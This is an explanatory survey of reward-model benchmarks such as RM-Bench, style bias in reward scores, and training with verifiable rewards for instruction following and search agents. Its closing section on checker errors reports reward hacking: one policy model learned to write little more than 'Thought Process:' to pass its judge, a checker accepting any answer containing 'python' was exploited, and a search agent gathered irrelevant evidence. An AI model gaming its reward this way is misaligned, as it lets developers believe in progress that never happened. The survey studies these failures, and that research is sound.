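Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's original answers are detailed and use Markdown, a simple way to format headings, lists and bold text. The team had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a detailed plain version, then summarise that version to make a short one. In chat, the correct answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in the detailed plain version and 40 in the short one.

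Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per item:

| Correct answer | Against a short wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer | Against a formatted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Easy, Normal and Hard scores are the averages of the cells with those labels. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2024 model with the best overall result, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its overall score is the average of the three, 70.1%. The four areas count equally, so a chat item has about four times the weight of a math item.

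A simplified model shows what the three scores measure. Suppose that a reward model adds a bonus b to the answer with the richer style, and let d be the amount by which it rates the content of the correct answer above that of the wrong one. It then succeeds on

- Easy, if d + b > 0
- Normal, if d > 0
- Hard, if d − b > 0.

A larger style bonus raises Easy accuracy and lowers Hard accuracy but leaves Normal accuracy unchanged. Normal accuracy is therefore the best guide to how well the model judges content, and the gap between Easy and Hard shows how much style affects its scores.

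### Results in 2024

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The paper's abstract gives 46.6% as the average performance of state-of-the-art models when style interferes, but that figure is the Hard score of the single model with the best overall average. Seven of the top 20 models scored above 50% on Hard. SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy, which suggests a bias towards shorter or plainer answers. A reward model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy, so a high Hard score alone does not show good judgement.

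Safety was the easiest area and code the hardest. Skywork's model averaged 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on math and 54.5% on code. Its Hard scores were 28.4% on math and 30.7% on code, so it usually scored a wrong solution with more detail or formatting higher than a correct one with less.

Some developers had tried to solve this problem with reward models that score correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues examined one such model, Nemotron-340B-Reward. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers on safety, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily on math and code.

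The team also compared two ways of learning from the same pairs. A classifier is trained to output a reward directly. A language model trained with DPO has no separate reward output, but its probabilities imply one:

R(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This compares the probability π that the trained model gives an answer with the probability π_ref that it had before this training. The constant β only sets the scale, and a further term that depends only on the prompt cancels out when two answers are compared. On four training sets, the DPO models scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher than the classifiers. Without the comparison to the original model, they scored lower than the classifiers on all four sets. The best DPO model in this experiment reached 62.1%, well below Skywork's 70.1%, so the result does not show that DPO would improve on the strongest reward models.

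### Later scores

Since then, Hou's group has developed its own reward methods, including RewardAgent and Pairwise RM, while the company Skywork AI has come close to the maximum score on RM-Bench. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs of answers and selected 26 million for training. People checked some of the pairs using search engines and other tools, and language models used the checked pairs as examples when labelling more. The training used the same pairwise loss as before.

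| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's 2024 model (8B) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M (experimental) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

The experimental version was also trained on some of the discarded pairs, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. Normal scores rose along with Hard scores, so these models seem better at judging content and less swayed by style. Data alone does not explain the scores, because the standard Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters were trained on the same 26 million pairs and scored ten points apart.

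Small generative reward models, which write an assessment before choosing, still score much further below the maximum. In November 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, reported 75.7% for their 8-billion-parameter model and 74.0% for their 4-billion-parameter model. Both still scored lowest on code.

### What a higher Hard score shows

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues tried to remove style bias without collecting new data. They trained a reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 pairs and estimated how changing each pair's weight would affect the model's loss on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They used these estimates to calculate weights that should improve results on Hard comparisons while worsening them on Easy ones. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in pairs with negative weights and trained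 the model again.

| Area | Easy, before → after | Normal, before → after | Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| Math | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| All areas | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Overall, Hard rose by 14.2 points, Easy fell by 14.0 and Normal fell by 1.5. The simplified model predicts roughly this if the style bonus shrinks and the judgement of content stays the same. The pattern is clearest in Chat, where Easy and Hard ended up almost equal and Normal hardly changed. Style affected the new model's scores much less, but the model was little better at spotting factual errors. That could still be useful, since padding its answers would increase a policy model's reward by less.

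The bias against length also led the new model to often score a refusal above a helpful answer to a harmless request, since the helpful answer is naturally longer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. Restoring these pairs to their normal weight reversed about two-thirds of the fall on Easy.

A more detailed target that treated each area separately almost eliminated this problem. The Hard score rose by 10.2 points and the Normal score by 0.6, but the model lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, compared with 1.4 points with the simpler target. The team used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to measure the result, so the gains may be smaller on other tests of style bias.

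### Are the labels right?

RM-Bench treats a correct answer as better than a wrong one, however short it is. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, object that a correct answer that was forced to be short may be worse than a detailed one with a small flaw. A user who asks for an explanation may learn more from the detailed answer.

For their audit, Land and Bikel ran 114 models on seven benchmarks. They flagged a label as suspect if stronger models were less likely to agree with it than weaker ones. These are the shares they flagged in RM-Bench:

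| Area | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15% | 13% | 32% |
| Code | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Math | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Safety | 6% | 5% | 5% |

GPT-5.4, as judge, classified 81% of the flagged labels across all the benchmarks as wrong or debatable. Some errors are unrelated to length. In one safety item, a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, and even the answer labeled correct begins by refusing to help with violence.

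The high share for Hard chat items supports the objection, but the audit's instructions may have raised that share. The models were instructed to consider the level of detail as well as accuracy, but not to let length affect their judgement.

The objection matters much less for Normal, which compares answers in the same style. Skywork's 2024 model was wrong on about a quarter of these comparisons, more than doubtful labels alone are likely to explain. The styles don't match perfectly, since the detailed wrong answers in chat average about 16% more tokens than the correct ones. In math, where the lengths are almost identical and few labels are in doubt, Wang and colleagues' original model scored 88.7% on Easy and 21.4% on Hard. This gap shows that style bias is real, even if the Hard chat score exaggerates it.

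Doubtful labels also affect the highest scores. The flagged shares on Hard average 13% across the four areas, so a reward model that disagreed with every flagged label but got every other item right would score about 87%. The experimental Skywork model scored 93.5%, so it must have agreed with some flagged labels. Land and Bikel found that the standard version, Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of flagged labels on preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38%. It may have seen test items during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Skywork has not released the training data, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

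### Does the score predict training results?

A reward model is useful only if it helps to produce better answers. To test this, Liu and colleagues took four reward models, each trained on a different dataset of 60,000 pairs, and used each one to train a policy model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. They then evaluated the policy models on math, code and safety.

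RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the policy models' results (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). The team calls RM-Bench's correlation strong in the abstract but, more accurately, moderate in the main text. It accounts for about 30% of the variation and is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. With only four reward models, the advantage over RewardBench could also be due to chance. The team used Hard scores for math and safety but Normal scores for code, reasoning that code answers tend to share a style. This is reasonable, but the result might differ with another choice.

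In a separate comparison on chat, reward models with higher Hard scores produced policy models that depended less on style. RM-Bench was designed to predict this effect, but the evidence again comes from only four models.

Larger studies suggest that how a reward model is used matters. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a test in which a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, mostly for new questions from real users. They first used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from a language model. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

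Malik and colleagues then used PPO to train policy models with 17 of the reward models, and found a much weaker relationship between benchmark scores and results. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policy models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they derived from a different base model than the policy model. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern, so a developer cannot choose a reward model by its leaderboard rank alone.

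*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why accuracy can mislead. It studied generative reward models, whose written reasons can be compared with reference reasons. Two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks, but the policy model trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. RRM-32B more often chose the right answer for a bad reason. In one example of this error, a reward model prefers a sympathetic reply because it uses bullet points.

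Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38. When Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the reasons were also sound, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. The sample was small and included several models that the team had trained to give better reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them, so the measure depends on Gemini's judgement.

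Lai and colleagues did not test RM-Bench, and its scores might predict training results better than those of the three benchmarks they used. RM-Bench changes the style of responses while keeping their content largely the same, so it can expose some choices made for bad reasons, even in reward models that give only a number. It cannot detect bad reasons unrelated to length or formatting.

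## Training models with rewards that can be checked, 2024–2026

Verifiable rewards, which come from checking an answer, let developers rely less on a reward model's scores. Hou and his colleagues first used such checks in 2024 to build training pairs, and later used them as rewards in reinforcement learning.

### ADELIE: training pairs from known answers

In *ADELIE*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to extract facts such as names, relations and events from text. General-purpose models often struggled with these tasks, whose instructions can define many categories and require an exact output format.

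In the first of two training stages, the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 83,585 extraction examples and 320,000 general ones. They shuffled the categories in the instructions and sometimes replaced their names with arbitrary labels, so that the model could not rely on categories it had memorised.

The second stage used DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. People often judge which answer is better, but extraction datasets already contain the correct output. The model answered each question five times, and a program scored each answer by how much wording it shared with the correct output. The best and worst answers became a pair if their scores differed enough. Other pairs combined the correct output with the model's worst answer. This gave 9,985 pairs without new human judgements.

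| Model | Extraction with fixed categories (F1) | Extraction without them (F1) | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3 | 39.6 | – |
| GPT-4 | 43.1 | – | – |
| ADELIE, after fine-tuning | 42.6 | 46.9 | 53.5 |
| ADELIE, after DPO | 42.7 | 47.6 | 53.8 |

The extraction scores are for prompts that included a few solved examples. Almost all of the gain came from the first stage. The team suggests that DPO added little because no people had judged the pairs. The crude measure may also be part of the reason, since it gives a correct fact a low score if the wording differs.

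### RewardAgent: adding checks to a preference score

Many instructions have no single correct answer but do set constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) make training examples of this kind in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*. They take a good existing answer, write down the constraints it already meets, and add them to the instruction. The answer then fits the longer instruction, whereas even strong models often break some constraints when they write a new answer.

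RewardAgent combines such checks with an ordinary reward model. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, define the reward for answer y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = λ r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ aᵢ(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's preference score and each aᵢ is the result of one check. The sum covers only the checks that the prompt calls for. The team set λ and all the weights wᵢ to 1.

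One instruction in the paper asks for a summary of at least 300 words about Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. Suppose that answer A is polished but contains commas and gives the wrong year for Raymond's death, while answer B is plainer but gets everything right. RewardAgent would compare them in four steps:

1. *Router.* A language model reads the instruction and a description of each available check. It selects both the factuality check and the instruction check, because the summary will contain facts and has to meet constraints.
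2. *Factuality agent.* This component looks for contradictions between the answers and finds the two years. It writes a query, gathers evidence and scores both answers. Checking only the differences takes far fewer queries than checking every claim.
3. *Instruction agent.* This component extracts the three constraints and writes a short Python program to test each one. A program returns 1 if the answer meets the constraint and 0 if it does not, and the agent averages the results. If a program crashes, the agent uses the error message to correct it.
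4. *Judger.* The last component adds these scores to the preference score, which comes from ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

With made-up preference scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the totals would be:

| Part of the reward | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Factuality | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Constraints | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Total | 1.37 | 2.60 |

A would have won on the preference score alone. But in the standard version, the evidence in step 2 comes from the language model's own memory, so an error there can be mistaken for a fact.

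#### Test results

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on the chat items of RM-Bench, the knowledge questions of JudgeBench, and their own benchmark, IFBench. IFBench has 444 pairs of answers, in which one meets every constraint and the other breaks at least one. In the hard subset, the worse answer breaks exactly one constraint.

| System | RM-Bench chat, Normal | RM-Bench chat, Hard | JudgeBench | IFBench, hard part | Overall |
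|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 76.7 | 34.6 | 51.9 | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 60.5 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.7 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 64.0 | 69.1 |
| RewardAgent with Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 67.8 | 63.2 |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 86.0 | 60.2 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 72.5 |

RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini scored higher than ArmoRM in both RM-Bench columns, which suggests that it judges content better and is less biased by style. The team considers the checks far from perfect, since the average score is only 72.5%.

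Dividing each check into separate steps improved the results. When the team replaced the factuality agent with a single direct score from GPT-4o mini, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%. Replacing the instruction agent in the same way lowered the IFBench score from 75.5% to 60.4%. Using Google for evidence lowered the JudgeBench score from 68.2% to 60.7%, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant material. The system was also weak at choosing which check to run, especially in the Llama version. When the team chose the right check for each benchmark by hand, this version's JudgeBench score rose from 52.9% to 73.1%.

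The team then used RewardAgent to pick the best of 32 answers from Llama 3 8B or GPT-4o. It picked better answers than ArmoRM did, both to factual questions and to instructions with constraints. They also used the Llama version to build DPO pairs from a 7-billion-parameter model's own answers to 20,000 instructions:

| Test | Before DPO | Pairs chosen by ArmoRM | Pairs chosen by RewardAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
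| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |

Training on ArmoRM's choices made the model worse at TriviaQA, while training on RewardAgent's did not. When the pairs were drawn from an existing collection of other models' answers, RewardAgent's choices again led to better results than ArmoRM's on TriviaQA and IFEval, but slightly worse results on TruthfulQA and CELLO.

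*Pairwise RM* (2025), listed in DBLP and written by the same six people as RM-Bench, takes a different approach, using a knockout tournament to pick the best of several answers. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) explains that this format needs only n − 1 comparisons for n answers but can eliminate a strong answer early in a difficult match.

### VerIF: checks as the whole reward

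RewardAgent keeps a preference score and checks only constraints that code can test. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, drop the preference score and check two kinds of constraint. Code tests the "hard" ones, which concern length, format and keywords. QwQ-32B, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, judges the "soft" ones, such as tone. The reward is

r = ½ [Code(y, C_h) + LLM(y, C_s)]

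where Code is 1 if answer y meets all the hard constraints C_h, and LLM is 1 if it meets all the soft constraints C_s. A 100-word email of the right length but the wrong tone would therefore earn ½.

A trial on IFBench supported this division. When the worse answer broke only hard constraints, code identified the better answer in 60.6% of pairs and QwQ in 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, code did so in 13.2% and QwQ in 48.1%. Three of these figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because both answers often got the same score.

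The team used constraint back-translation to produce about 22,000 training instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. The instructions needed no reference answers because the reward depends only on the constraints. The model being trained writes 16 answers to each instruction. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

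The team trained two models in this way. One was an early version of the open model Tulu 3 that had gone through fine-tuning but not preference training. These are its results, with those of the ablations, in which the team changed or removed part of the checker:

| Checker used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
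| VerIF | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ checks all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ checks soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code checks hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| VerIF with Qwen2.5-72B instead of QwQ | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

When the reward came from code checks alone, the CFBench score fell below its starting point. About 78% of the constraints in the training data are soft, so this reward did not cover most of them. Qwen2.5-72B was a worse checker than QwQ, which is less than half its size but reasons at length.

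The finished Tulu 3, trained on about 271,000 preference pairs and some verifiable rewards, scored 79.7 on IFEval, below the VerIF model. The second model in the study, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, improved from 59.9 to 75.6. Neither model lost much general ability. The Tulu model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 78.8 to 83.4.

QwQ is slow and took up about 80% of the time in each training step, so the team trained a 7-billion-parameter checker on 130,000 of QwQ's judgements. The checker ran on one graphics processor instead of eight, and the model trained with it reached 80.0 on IFEval.

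### Rewarding evidence as well as answers

A search agent is a language model that searches the web for facts over many steps before answering. Developers usually reward it only for a correct final answer, which it can reach by guessing or by following one clue and ignoring the rest. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for showing the evidence.

Their training questions come from random paths through knowledge graphs, with some of the names hidden. One such question might be: "Which team drafted the 206-centimetre basketball player whose son shares his name?" A language model splits it into three statements:

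- Team E₀ drafted player E₁.
- E₁ is 206 centimetres tall.
- E₁ has a son, E₂, with the same name.

A statement counts only if the agent's final response names everyone and everything in it, the web pages the agent cites support it, and it connects to the answer through other supported statements. Suppose the agent names a player who fits the second and third statements, but the team never drafted that player. The first statement then fails, so nothing links the player to the team and none of the statements count.

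The full reward is

R = (1 − α)R₀ + αR₀R̂

where R₀ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.3. R̂ is the share of statements that count, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the question. If the best attempt satisfies all three statements, a correct answer with two of them earns 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅔ = 0.9. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the agent documents it.

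Zhang and colleagues trained agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 2,234 questions. These are their accuracies on four sets of difficult search questions, with up to 128,000 tokens for each search:

| Agent and reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| 4B, final answer only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
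| 4B, answer and evidence | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 30B, final answer only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30B, answer and evidence | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Rewarding only the final answer sometimes made the agents worse. During this training they searched less and less, and often settled on an answer without checking every clue. The evidence reward reversed this trend. On a sample of BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents had solved, the agent trained with the evidence reward proved an average of 5.2 of 10.1 statements, compared with 4.0 for the agent trained on final answers alone.

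Raising α, which sets the size of the extra reward, to 0.5 lowered the 4B agent's scores on all four tests. Giving the extra reward for evidence even when the answer was wrong left the agent worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

### When constraints interfere with the task

VerIF rewards a model for meeting constraints but not for solving the underlying problem. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that the two can conflict, even when the constraints should be easy to meet.

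They first collected problems that a model had solved. From each successful answer, they derived five constraints that the answer already met, one each for method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then added these constraints to the problem and gave it to the model again. Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of problems that the model still solves.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Multi-step questions | Code | Average SustainScore |
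|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

All four models scored above 90 on IFEval, yet GPT-4.1 mini failed almost half of the coding problems it had previously solved. Some failed answers contained faulty reasoning, while others had the right core solution but broke an output requirement. The models' attention to the constraints was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones, which suggests but does not prove that the constraints distract them.

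The constraints account for only part of the loss. In one control, the team reworded mathematics problems to the same length without adding constraints. Six models failed 2.1–7.4% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 8.7–13.5% with constraints. A manual check found that 2.5% of the constraints did not match the original answer. With five constraints per problem, roughly one problem in eight may contain a faulty constraint.

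A developer who rewards only constraint-following could therefore train a model to produce well-formatted wrong answers. VerIF's tests of general ability might not reveal this, because they did not add constraints to the problems. A safer reward would also require a correct solution wherever a program can check one, as Zhang and colleagues' formula does. In the SustainScore study, reinforcement learning seemed to improve both task performance and robustness to constraints, while fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning improved performance but made models less robust to constraints. The team calls this comparison preliminary.

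Safety and helpfulness may conflict in a similar way. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons. They also found that many of these neurons matter for helpfulness, but that helpfulness requires a different pattern of activity in them.

### Errors in the checker

A verifiable reward is only as reliable as its checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur.

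Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.7. A model trained with this checker still learns in the right direction, and the errors usually only slow it down. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed.

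Errors that a model can learn to exploit are much more harmful. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Language models are vulnerable as checkers because they tend to accept wrong answers. One policy model learned to write little more than "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted as an answer. Rule-based checkers more often reject right answers in an unexpected format.

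Hou's group ran into this problem too. When Zhang and colleagues removed the requirement that statements connect to the answer, their agent learned to collect evidence about irrelevant people and things that happened to fit individual statements. Its BrowseComp score fell from 17.5 to 15.1. In the VerIF experiments, rewards rose faster with QwQ as the only checker than with code alone, and Peng and colleagues suggest that a language model may be easier to exploit than code. The damage was limited, since the models trained with QwQ alone still improved on IFEval, which uses programs to check answers.

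Human reviewers agreed with 95.1% of the evidence judgements in Zhang and colleagues' system and 97.7% of its identifications of names. But the reviewers examined only ten searches, all by an agent that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi warn that a checker's accuracy can change as the model's answers change. In one study of medical questions with a weak judge, the share of newly rewarded criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.
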